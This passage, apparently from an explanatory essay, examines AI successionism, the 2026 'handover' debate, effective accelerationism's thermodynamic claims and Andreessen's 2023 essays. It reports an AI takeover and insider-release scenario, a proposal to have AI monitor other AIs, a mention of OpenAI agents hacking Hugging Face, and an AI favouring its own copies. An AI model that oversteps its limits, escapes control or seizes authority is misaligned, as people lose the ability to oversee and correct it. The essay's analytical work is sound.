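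That condition is demanding, because being intelligent enough to take power doesn't guarantee consciousness or good aims. A system could win every contest for resources and feel nothing, leaving nobody to enjoy the result, or it could be conscious and spend eternity on something worthless. Sutton himself said that succession would be OK "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back. He hasn't shown that they are, and a universe with both humans and AI might be better than one with only AI.

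Landymore objects that successionists treat humanity as expendable while assuming that intelligent, conscious beings have an important role in the universe. These positions don't quite contradict each other, because one can value consciousness wherever it occurs. But about eight billion conscious people are already alive, and anyone who values consciousness needs a very good reason to accept their deaths for the sake of beings that may never exist.

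Even if succession were certain, people could still delay it, as Lê says of Land's process, and influence what kind of machine took over.

### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who writes about advanced AI, accepts that something other than humanity should eventually lead. He thinks it would be absurd for moral value to depend forever on a human trait such as opposable thumbs. But he wants a "worthy successor", meaning an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life. He looks especially for consciousness and the ability to keep growing into new forms of life and value.

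Faggella thinks an arms race between companies is unlikely to produce such a machine. He has called for international governance of the most advanced AI, and in 2025 he told Wired that his group, if anything, favoured slowing AI down so people could make sure it was going in the right direction.

This combination makes sense because Faggella would welcome only a conscious successor. Unlike a person who would welcome any successor, he needs someone to determine whether a machine is conscious before it takes over, while people can still refuse it. He therefore needs a safety body more than an ordinary software company does. That body would have a harder job than any existing one, because no one currently has a reliable test for consciousness.

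A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, a discussion among effective altruists, similarly argues that even someone who wants a flourishing superintelligence has to solve the alignment problem first, because a misaligned one would pursue arbitrary goals rather than its own or anyone else's wellbeing. Another participant replies that a misaligned AI might still be very good at making itself happy. That is possible, but it would depend on luck, and a successionist who cares about the result has reason to want better odds.

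Hostility to safety bodies doesn't require successionism either. Garry Tan dislikes AI regulation and wants human abundance. Verdon, who is indifferent to whether intelligence is biological, holds both views, but refuting one does not refute the other.

### Hendrycks on compassion and extinction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, thinks the most dangerous successionists are utilitarians rather than accelerationists. Utilitarians judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce, regardless of whose it is. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) calls Sutton, Page and Verdon accelerationists because they treat greater intelligence as an evolutionary advantage that should be allowed to win. He describes this as a "might makes right" ideology.

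Simple arithmetic explains his worry. Suppose computers could one day hold a trillion minds, each as happy as a typical person. Eight billion humans would then have less than 1 percent of all wellbeing. Making the digital minds 1 percent happier would add more wellbeing than all of humanity contributes, so a strict utilitarian who had to choose would favor the digital minds.

Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter than humans, and about 10 percent because AI will be morally superior. These estimates don't come from a survey, so they are weak evidence. Hendrycks adds that people with such views may keep quiet, and mentions Michael Druggan, who left Musk's company xAI after posting about his philosophy of AI. That may well be true, but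 it makes the size of the group very hard to check, since people who don't hold these views are silent about them too.

Hendrycks also lists friendships, marriages and former jobs that connect leaders at Anthropic and other companies with effective altruism. He concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. But he fears that if the public votes to limit AI's power, some employees who believe their AI would govern better than voters do might release it anyway and accept the risk of extinction. The scenario isn't absurd, but he has no evidence that anyone at an AI company is planning this. His closest examples are the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs", and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who wrote that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI. Davidson was comparing AI with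 a single human ruler, as Hendrycks acknowledges, and not with a democracy.

Several effective altruists answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. One said that their movement is almost obsessively concerned with preventing extinction. A utilitarian may also want humans to stay in charge because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing, or might suffer. The same commenter complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. This criticism is fair, although a principle that recommends extinction deserves more suspicion than one that recommends freeing slaves.

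Hendrycks offers Eigenism in place of both philosophies. It weights each individual's concern for others by how closely they are connected. A parent may care more for her own child than for a stranger but should still care about the stranger. Hendrycks (2026) developed the theory in *Eigenism* to work out what an AI has reason to care about when people can copy it, pause it or merge it with another. Effective altruist critics object that the theory seems to justify prejudice, because people may feel closer to others of their own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that it supports racism. One critic replies that a table in his paper gives the family dog about three-quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined.

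Another difficulty is that an AI that followed Eigenism might feel closest to its own copies, and there could be millions of them. Unless its makers somehow connected it closely with people, it might favour the copies over us.

Hendrycks wants the government to eventually keep "utilitarian insider threats" from influencing AI companies. Officials would find it hard to identify utilitarians, and a free country should hesitate to screen employees for their moral philosophy. A safety body could reduce the same danger by ensuring that no small group can release a model alone, whatever its members believe.

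### The handover debate

In late 2026 the argument shifted from extinction to control. "Handover" means giving AI systems authority over society's most important decisions. A person can support it without accepting human extinction, and can still expect humans to live long and comfortable lives.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited an old company slide that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of life-critical decisions in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. The reasoning resembles the case for self-driving cars, where insisting on a human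 driver leads to more deaths once a machine is clearly safer. Mills also reported Amodei's view that people will often want to keep control, even where they would choose less well than an AI.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. He wrote that people have defended autocracy since ancient times by saying it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up self-government. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished governing the world from driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where his view of automation is mixed. He also said Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for its AI, Claude, to build its own successors without meaningful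 human supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover. Like Critch's figures, this is one person's estimate. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements, with the slide as the closest thing to an exception. On the public evidence, Amodei seems to be right about his own position, but his denial doesn't show what the employees think.

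His distinction between governing and doing tasks is also less secure than he suggests. Castro (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the industry finds it increasingly hard to keep the two questions apart. A finance ministry might ask an AI for forecasts, then for draft budgets, and then adopt the drafts because nobody on the staff can improve them. The minister would still sign every budget, but the AI would have made most of the decisions. Ball describes the same process in companies, and it could happen in government even under a leader who sincerely opposed handover. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon similarly told Mowshowitz's readers that opposing a handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations keep finding they succeed by giving more of themselves to AI.

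Mowshowitz thinks none of the companies has a workable alternative to handover. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI have both rejected handover. Barak suggests using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz admires the proposal but points out that it would need a cap on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids both handover and something at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build it than lose human control, but they also intend to keep building smarter AI. They would need a way to notice when those two commitments conflict.

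## The founding texts of effective accelerationism

Moravec and Sutton used evolution and robotics to argue for machine successors. The founders of effective accelerationism, who began publishing in 2022, appealed to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. They also drew from it the political conclusion that regulators and cautious engineers should stop trying to control AI.

### Four Twitter accounts

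During the Covid pandemic, a few engineers who posted under pseudonyms held late-night voice conversations on Twitter about where civilisation was going. Nadia Asparouhova recounts in The New Atlantis that many of them worked for large technology companies and found their employers timid. On 31 May 2022 four of these accounts (Beff Jezos, bayeslord, zestular and creatine_cycle) launched e/acc. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* reproduces the post in which creatine_cycle announced having "just invented a new philosophy with the boys". The next day Verdon, who ran the Beff Jezos account, wrote in an angrier tone that e/acc is what happens when machine-learning engineers tire of "technocrats and authoritarians" who want to be the gatekeepers of AI.

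Zestular, who also used the name "swarthy", published the first newsletter, a list of ten points, on launch day. Its overriding goal for humanity is to preserve "the light of consciousness", a phrase Elon Musk had used to argue for settling other planets. The newsletter describes technology and markets as a single unstoppable force, "technocapital", that is gaining power. It defines e/acc as ideas and practices that make a "technocapital singularity" as likely as possible, so consciousness can flourish.

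The newsletter is more candid about danger than much of what e/acc's supporters wrote later. Swarthy acknowledged that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life in our corner of the universe, but said that stalling progress has risks too. A safety researcher could agree with both statements and disagree only about which risk is larger. Verdon later put the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at "zero or near zero", according to the philosopher Émile Torres in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*.

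Swarthy also wrote that nobody can stop technocapital but that humans can affect when the great change comes. Like Lê's version of Land, this view allows for delay, and many regulators would try to achieve only that.

### The man behind Beff Jezos

Verdon, a Canadian, worked on quantum computing at Google. He described the origin of his pseudonym in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers. He said he felt watched at work and found that limits on his speech were also restricting his thinking. He chose a name that would make people suspect the writer worked at Amazon. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his employer or status.

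To start a company, he eventually left his job, sold his car, moved in with his parents, borrowed money and bought $100,000 worth of AI processors. He now runs Extropic, which designs chips meant to run AI on far less energy.

Verdon and bayeslord were still anonymous in March 2023, when they debated AI safety on the Moment of Zen podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023). Forbes identified Verdon that December, against his will. A media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver had matched recordings of his voice to recordings of Beff Jezos, and Forbes defended the disclosure as in the public interest. By then the Beff Jezos account had attracted praise from Marc Andreessen, while detractors called it "unhinged", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

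Verdon said in the 2026 interview that he had made the character extreme on purpose. He thought Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate towards two poles and that AI safety already occupied one, so he took the other despite having more nuanced opinions. His longer texts and interviews are therefore a better guide to his beliefs than his tweets.

Asparouhova sees e/acc mainly as a counterweight to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, including fears about AI and wider public worries about the technology industry. Verdon said in a Twitter conversation that he wanted an ideology in which engineers and builders were the heroes, because many engineers at large technology companies had learned to be ashamed of their work. This helps explain why people who had nothing to do with AI joined the movement. Asparouhova adds that Verdon and bayeslord have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human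 welfare. Bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering", though he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

Torres, a critic of both movements, treats the quarrel between e/acc and effective altruism as a family dispute. Torres is thinking mainly of longtermists, the effective altruists who give great weight to people who might live in the far future. Both sides want civilisation to spread through space, and neither insists that its future members be biological. The resemblance is real, but Torres understates the remaining disagreement, because a shared goal doesn't help much if one side thinks rapid AI development will end in disaster before they reach it.

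### The argument of the "Notes"

Beff and bayeslord published "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" on 10 July 2022. Verdon recalled in his 2026 interview that he wrote it in his last two weeks of holiday before starting his company. It is a string of short points, some of them repetitive, which amount to this argument:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
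2. Living things do this well, which is why life arose, reproduces and evolves.
3. Intelligence does it better still, by finding patterns that lead to more resources. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
4. Such systems adapt faster when their parts vary more.
5. Central control suppresses variety, because a varied society is harder to control.
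6. People should help the process along. They should therefore let markets find uses for new technology, including AI, and resist heavy regulation.

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, and entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out into forms that can't. A charged battery contains free energy. After the battery has powered a torch for a few hours, that energy has spread into the surrounding air as heat, making it slightly warmer. The total amount of energy is the same, but entropy has risen and the energy can no longer power a torch.

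### Testing the physics

Writing as Beff, Verdon claims that physics "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. He says this follows from results by the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. The relation that Crooks published in 1999 does contain an exponential:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(ΔS/k)

P(forward) is the probability that a system follows a particular path. P(reverse) is the probability that it follows the same path backwards when any outside forces also run backwards. ΔS is the total entropy produced in the system and its surroundings, and k is Boltzmann's constant, a very small number. If a process produces entropy of 10k, it is exp(10), or about 22,000, times as likely as its reversal.

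That is a tiny amount of entropy. A cell produces roughly twice as much when it wastes the energy of a single molecule of ATP, its chemical fuel. A breaking egg produces so much more that nobody will ever see a broken egg reassemble itself.

But the relation compares a process with its own reversal, and Verdon needs to compare one future with another. Suppose a small system could follow either of two paths, with these invented probabilities:

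| | Entropy produced | Probability of the path | Probability of its reversal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10k | 0.001 | 0.000000045 | about 22,000 |
| Path B | 2k | 0.9 | 0.122 | about 7.4 |

Both paths obey the Crooks relation, but path B is 900 times as likely even though path A produces five times as much entropy. One therefore can't infer how likely something is to happen from how hard it is to undo.

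Verdon's other source is Jeremy England, a physicist who tried to explain how lifelike behaviour could emerge from ordinary matter. In "Statistical physics of self-replication" (2013), England derived the minimum heat that something must give off to copy itself at a given speed. His result doesn't predict that anything will copy itself.

England came closer to what Verdon needs in "Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly" (2015), which compares different outcomes from the same starting point. In its formula, an outcome becomes more likely if the system absorbs and disperses more energy on the way to it. But the probability also depends on the energy of the final arrangement and on how easily the system can reach it. The outcome with more dissipation is therefore more likely only if the other factors don't outweigh it, and nobody has calculated those factors for an economy with AI regulation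 and one without. Torres points out that England's theory is speculative and that England doesn't extend it to companies or capitalism.

The claim that life is the universe's best way of making entropy also has a simpler problem. The Moon absorbs about nine-tenths of the sunlight that reaches it and radiates the energy away as heat, while Earth reflects about three-tenths of its sunlight back into space. A lifeless rock can therefore turn a larger share of the available sunlight into waste heat than a planet with life.

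Verdon has since changed his emphasis. He told Manifold that he wants to maximise civilisation's "coherence time", meaning how long it sustains itself in an organised state. He cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes living things as systems that predict their surroundings to survive, and says he is preparing formal papers with people from Friston's circle.

This is an improvement, since lasting a long time sounds more worthwhile than producing waste heat, but it conflicts with the earlier goal. Photosynthetic bacteria have lasted more than two billion years on very little power, while a civilisation that raced to capture energy might destroy itself in a few centuries. If persistence is what matters, extinction is the worst possible outcome. A delay that made it less likely could easily be worthwhile, so a safety campaigner could adopt Verdon's new goal without changing any policies.

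### Testing the biology

The claim about variety relies on a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the inherited variance in fitness, where fitness means roughly how fast a type multiplies.

Suppose that half a population grows by 1 percent a generation and the other half by 3 percent, and that offspring take after their parents. Average growth is 2 percent. Each half differs from the average by one percentage point, or 0.01, so the variance, which is the average of the squared differences, is 0.0001. Average growth should therefore rise by about 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points, in a generation.

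If a population starts with 100 slow individuals, whose numbers grow by 1 percent per generation, and 100 fast ones, whose numbers grow by 3 percent, there will be 101 slow and 103 fast ones after a generation. Average growth will then have risen from 2 percent to 2.0098 percent. After 100 generations the fast type will make up about 88 percent of the population, and average growth will be about 2.75 percent. If everyone had grown by 2 percent from the start, average growth would have stayed at 2 percent. Once only the fast type remains, average growth stops rising until a new type appears.

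Verdon is right that a population without variety can't adapt by selection. He makes the same argument about industry, telling Hsu that free markets send out "many walkers in the landscape of ideas". He counts his own company among these walkers because it is trying an approach to chips that most of the industry ignores. He says somebody should try it whether or not it works.

Fisher's theorem does not account for a variant that can destroy the whole population. Suppose a new type grows by 5 percent a generation but brings a 1 percent chance each generation of killing everyone. Selection favours this type because the danger falls equally on all types, which means the safer ones gain no advantage from being safe. If it persists for 100 generations, the population's chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

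People who fear a catastrophe from AI think competition may favor reckless companies right up to the disaster. The company that takes the most risks could win the most customers, and if its system escaped control, its careful competitors would suffer along with everybody else.

If humanity lived on several planets, a disaster on one might spare the rest, which is one reason Verdon wants to expand into space. But there is no self-sustaining space colony yet, so all the experiments are taking place in the same population.

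In the interview, Hsu said that the people Verdon calls doomers would gladly accept variety if they could make the worst outcomes very unlikely. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade". He argued that the extreme outcomes include the great innovations, so cutting off the extremes would lose those too, and that a society that has become too rigid will crack when conditions change.

This is sometimes true. A regulator that rejects every unfamiliar drug will reject some excellent ones. But people can often reduce the bad extremes more than the good ones. Drug trials block harmful treatments and let through effective ones, though imperfectly and with some delay. Engineers test new aircraft with a small crew before passengers fly on them. Verdon compares accelerationists to investors who grow rich by taking "calculated risks", but an investor who calculates well doesn't put everything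 he owns into one company.

Verdon made a similar exception himself later in the interview. He said that companies improve because badly run ones fail, while governments improve slowly because letting whole countries fail would be devastating for the people in them. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to the whole planet.

### From what the universe favours to what people should do

Even if e/acc's physics were correct, its argument would be incomplete. Verdon wrote that e/acc follows the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. A reader of the "Notes" replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor says the universe wills her death so that the nutrients in her body can feed new living things, and gives her a detailed lecture on how nitrogen moves through soil. Even if the lecture were accurate, it would not be a reason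 to let her die.

In Truthdig, Torres makes the same objection more formally, accusing Verdon of deriving what ought to happen from what does happen, a mistake philosophers have recognised since David Hume described it in the eighteenth century. A valid argument for doing something needs at least one premise about what is good or right, and thermodynamics doesn't supply one.

Verdon has two replies, neither of which depends on the universe having a will. The first is that morality needs an objective measure. He says suffering isn't an objective quantity in physics, and he regards pleasure and pain as rough signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. In his view, a philosophy that pursued these signals for their own sake would end in drugs, slot machines and endless short videos. He thinks energy is a better measure, and compares critics who find this inhuman to the people who attacked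 Galileo for saying the Earth was not the centre of the universe.

Many philosophers share his worry about a life of pure stimulation. However, being easy to measure doesn't make something good. A thermometer objectively measures the temperature in a house, but the reading doesn't determine how warm the house should be.

Verdon is referring to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. A Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II all the energy of its star, and a Type III all the energy of its galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan turned this into a formula, K = (log₁₀ P − 6)/10, where P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives a K of about 0.73. Reaching Type I would take about 500 times as much power.

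The Kardashev scale measures how much power a civilization uses, not how its people live. A planet of prison camps and a planet of prosperous free cities would have the same K if they used the same power. People usually want more energy for warm homes, hospitals and travel, but on Verdon's account the energy matters more than what people use it for.

His other reply is a warning, which he gave to Hsu, that people must "accelerate or die" because those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. This turns the moral claim into practical advice, so it escapes Hume's objection, but the advice is only good for people whose aims acceleration would serve. A country might need AI to keep up with its neighbours and still want every country to go more slowly. Similarly, each fisherman in a bay may have to catch as much as he can this year, although all of them would be better off with a limit.

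Verdon doubts that such a limit could hold. He said nobody really has the power to stop progress, and that if America and China agreed to pause AI development, both would carry on in secret. Yet he also said that e/acc's campaign against AI regulation had won, "at least for now", and that without it there would have been "pretty bad outcomes". If an online movement can prevent bad outcomes by changing policy, then people do have a choice to make.

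### The argument without the physics

Verdon gives two reasons for opposing regulators, and neither depends on thermodynamics. He argues that central authorities know too little to steer technology well and that concentrated control over AI would itself be dangerous.

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people and that a price system uses it better than a planner could. Verdon, who complains in the "Notes" about officials' simple models of society, extends Hayek's argument to very capable machines. He told Hsu that a central intelligence, however clever, has only a limited number of samples of its surroundings.

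In 2026 he said that he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thought some balance was important. He argued that since so little information reaches the top, only a little control should come back down. His example was the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, which sets one interest rate and leaves the other decisions to companies.

That is a sensible principle, and it leaves room for a good deal of regulation. A speed limit works even though the authority that sets it doesn't know where drivers are going. Similarly, officials don't need to predict the future of the economy to require developers to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Verdon's argument is much stronger against a ministry that tries to choose which AI products should exist than against a few simple limits on the worst dangers.

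Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, pressed Verdon in a 2024 debate on whether any technology should be banned. One example they discussed was leaded petrol, a hard case for anyone who trusts markets to sort good technologies from bad. Lead made engines run better but poisoned people who hadn't bought the petrol, so refiners had little financial reason to remove it, and governments eventually made them do so.

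Verdon's fear of concentrated control is harder to answer. In the interview he said that most safety advocates mean well, but that an organisation with exclusive control of the most powerful AI would attract people who want power for themselves and could push its well-meaning founders aside. He mentioned Dario Amodei, whom he considers a good person, and claimed that Anthropic had already lost control over how the American government used its model.

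Hsu helped Verdon turn this into an argument against slowing AI at all. If one small country continued, it would overtake the others, so a lasting slowdown would need a world government. That government would have to watch every computer, and whoever ran it could rule everyone else. Verdon imagined the government using a single powerful AI to manufacture the public's consent, and said he would rather die than let that happen.

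A permanent worldwide ban might require surveillance on that scale, and people who propose one should explain how they would prevent abuse. For now, though, training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are far easier to find than a computer in a basement. Verdon hopes his chips will deliver 10,000 times as much intelligence per watt. If they do, AI will become much harder to control. Some governments may feel pressed to agree on limits before that happens.

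The argument also applies poorly to existing safety bodies. A government institute that tests models but can't forbid their release has far less power than a world government, and so does a company's board. For the argument to cover them, Verdon would have to show that modest oversight tends to grow into total control. Governments have regulated aircraft and medicines for generations without taking total control.

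He added that a world that slowed down might lack the technology to deflect an asteroid. An impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once in 100 million years. A century's delay would therefore carry roughly a one-in-a-million chance of such an impact, far less than almost any estimate of the risk from AI that safety researchers take seriously.

### Spreading the power around

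Verdon wants as many people as possible to have capable AI, as an alternative to central control. He wants developers to publish their models openly, and he proposes a "Second Amendment" for computing power, after the American right to bear arms. Everyone would own an AI that no company or government could secretly manipulate. He wants a smaller gap between the strongest and the weakest, though he doesn't expect every home to have a supercomputer. He argues that rough equality would prevent anyone from dominating the rest, and that people with good AI could defend themselves against people who misused it.

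Torres compares this to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. Verdon agreed when one of the documentary makers summed up the idea as "a good guy with a good AI".

How well spreading power works depends on whether defending is as easy as attacking. It may be in computer security, where an AI that finds a flaw can also help repair it, but it probably isn't with disease. If one person in ten million wanted to release a deadly virus, there would be about 800 of them worldwide. Any of them could succeed alone, while the defenders would have to detect the virus, design a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade billions of people to take it. Spreading power reduces the danger of tyranny but increases the danger of such attacks, and a sound policy would have to consider both.

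Verdon is also less consistent about concentrated power than his argument requires. In December 2023 he defended billionaires' influence as "kind of proof-of-stake voting" (Fortune, 2023). In a proof-of-stake cryptocurrency, people who commit more money have more say in approving transactions. He could reply that billionaires compete with one another and can lose their fortunes, and he did tell Hsu that he wants Musk to have competitors. Still, anyone worried about what a few people might do with powerful AI has reason to worry about rich owners as well as officials.

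### Whether worrying makes it worse

Verdon's newest complaint is that safety advocates bring about what they fear. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle at Warwick for a fiction that makes itself real. He told Manifold that people steer towards whatever they think about, as a car goes where its driver looks. A laboratory that studies terrible viruses may let one escape, and a company preoccupied with cyberattacks may train a model that is good at them. He says AI doom would be much less likely if people stopped thinking about it.

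Some history supports Verdon. Fear of advanced AI helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, which then raced to build it. Research into dangerous capabilities can also create them, and safety bodies should weigh that risk before they commission any. But airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures, and this makes crashes rarer. Whether attention to a danger helps or harms depends on what people do with it, so Verdon has a reason to choose safety research carefully rather than abandon it.

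His position on regulation is more tentative than his slogans suggest. Near the end of the interview he said "Maybe we can have some regulation for AI", but added that none of the current proposals had the right scope and that no regulation was best "until we figure out how this technology truly works". If nobody yet understands the technology, his near-zero estimate of the risk needs as much caution as his opponents' higher ones. Someone also has to study how it works, and government institutes and outside evaluators already do part of that work.

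## Marc Andreessen's two essays of 2023

Verdon and his friends wrote mainly for other engineers, but Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI, took similar ideas to politicians and the public. In June he published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Shin (2023) reports in Fortune that he told the technology writer Ben Thompson he did so because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. In October he followed it with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Beff Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints".

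Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* proposes Andreessen as the "paradigmatic tech accelerationist". He would probably accept being called an accelerationist, since in his manifesto he declares a belief in accelerationism and defines it as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

### Whether a machine must be alive to be dangerous

The June essay considers five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, and help bad people do bad things. Andreessen accepts only the last.

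Andreessen calls the fear that AI will cause human extinction a category error. He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution shaped them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that AI has no goals "because it's not alive" and will no more come alive than a toaster will.

Andreessen is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring an animal's fears and ambitions with it. But a system doesn't need to be alive to choose actions that lead to a result. A chess program captures a queen because its designers made it choose moves that lead to winning. A capable system is dangerous if the actions it chooses to reach a result harm people, as when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026.

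In his annotations to the essay, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out that Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor of infinite patience and compassion, but describes AI as mere code when he discusses its dangers. Andreessen could answer that a tutor doesn't need feelings to act patiently, but then another system wouldn't need them to act aggressively either.

Andreessen also asks what evidence would prove the worriers wrong, and how anyone would know a danger zone was near. These were good questions in 2023, when people who feared extinction often argued from first principles. But they are a reason to fund testing, which produces the kind of evidence he says is missing.

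Andreessen regards alarm about AI as a moral panic, like earlier ones about electric lighting, cars and radio, and cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of such episodes. He concedes that a panic can contain a legitimate concern. Jacobs objects that the archive leaves out people who predicted harm correctly. The physician Alice Hamilton, for instance, warned about leaded petrol in 1925. A collection of failed warnings can't show how often warnings fail, and even if nine in ten warnings failed, a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be far too high to ignore.

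Andreessen bases his argument about harmful output on his experience of social media. Once companies had a system for removing the worst posts, he says, officials and activists kept demanding that they remove more. It is reasonable to worry that rules on what chatbots may say would expand in the same way. But he uses "AI alignment" as a name for such rules, and researchers usually mean something else by it. People who disagree about hate speech can still agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone make smallpox.

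The danger Andreessen does accept is misuse. He proposes to address it by enforcing existing laws and using AI to defend against hackers, diseases and terrorists. Prosecuting those responsible for a pandemic would do little to remedy it, so his proposal would depend mostly on defence.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen then asks who gains from AI regulation, using a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983 while working at the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle's example was a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. As Lee explains in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, while bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal, taxed competitors for a day. The bootleggers' financial interest alone might not have won the ban, but the Baptists gave legislators a moral reason to pass it.

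Yandle thought many regulations worked this way. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he wrote that industry and labour want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully built rule can provide it while citizens think the rule serves only the public. By 1999 he was arguing that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, according to *Author Interview* (2014).

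Andreessen sets his version in the Prohibition era. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could be catastrophic, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected them from start-ups and free, openly published models. He says the bootleggers usually win through regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to benefit themselves.

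Andreessen adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. This stretches Yandle's model, in which the bootlegger profits because a rule removes his competitors. A university researcher has no product for such a rule to protect. Researchers may gain from public alarm, but that alone doesn't discredit their warnings, just as earning a living from heart disease doesn't discredit a cardiologist's advice.

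The best evidence of capture is a clause that burdens rivals and adds little safety. A standard example is the American air pollution law of 1977, which required new coal-fired power stations to remove a share of the sulphur from their emissions, even if they burned very low-sulphur coal. Eastern mine owners and miners benefited because power companies had less reason to buy clean western coal. A simple limit on emissions would have cleaned the air more cheaply. For an AI law, similar evidence might be a licence that only existing developers could easily obtain, lobbying records showing that those developers asked for it, and a later fall in new competitors without any improvement in safety.

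A large company's support for a law is much weaker evidence. The company may want to restrain a reckless rival, reassure its customers or avoid a harsher law. It helps to check whether it also supports rules that would cost it more than its competitors. For example, a rule that applies only to developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would probably do little to protect those developers from start-ups.

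Andreessen's evidence of regulatory capture is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. He says the big banks took it over and are now much larger than in 2008. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the act, and banks can also grow with the economy. To show capture, he would have to compare their growth with how much they would have grown without the law. Small banks' complaints about the cost of complying would have been better evidence.

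Proof of regulatory capture wouldn't settle whether a rule is good. Closing bars on Sunday may have reduced drunkenness even if bootleggers profited from it. Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

Andreessen has a financial interest of his own. When the June essay appeared, Fortune noted that his firm was involved in several AI ventures, and he ends the essay by promising to back AI engineers. Those ventures would probably be worth more under looser rules, and he later helped to fund an election campaign against stricter ones. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist who had served in several administrations, applies Yandle's model to deregulation as well. In that case, an investor could be the bootlegger and a sincere believer in free markets could be the Baptist.

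Andreessen's investments in AI are a good reason to check his facts and look for what he leaves out, but they don't make his arguments wrong. He may have invested in AI because he already believed in it, and people with similar financial interests can disagree with him. For example, *Why AI may not save the world* is by a private-equity investor who is extremely optimistic about AI but finds Andreessen's understanding of its risks "quite basic".

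### The manifesto

The October manifesto is mostly a list of beliefs, but it contains an argument about growth. Andreessen says everything good is "downstream of growth", and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely, because populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited. In his view, anyone who slows technology slows the improvement of everything else.

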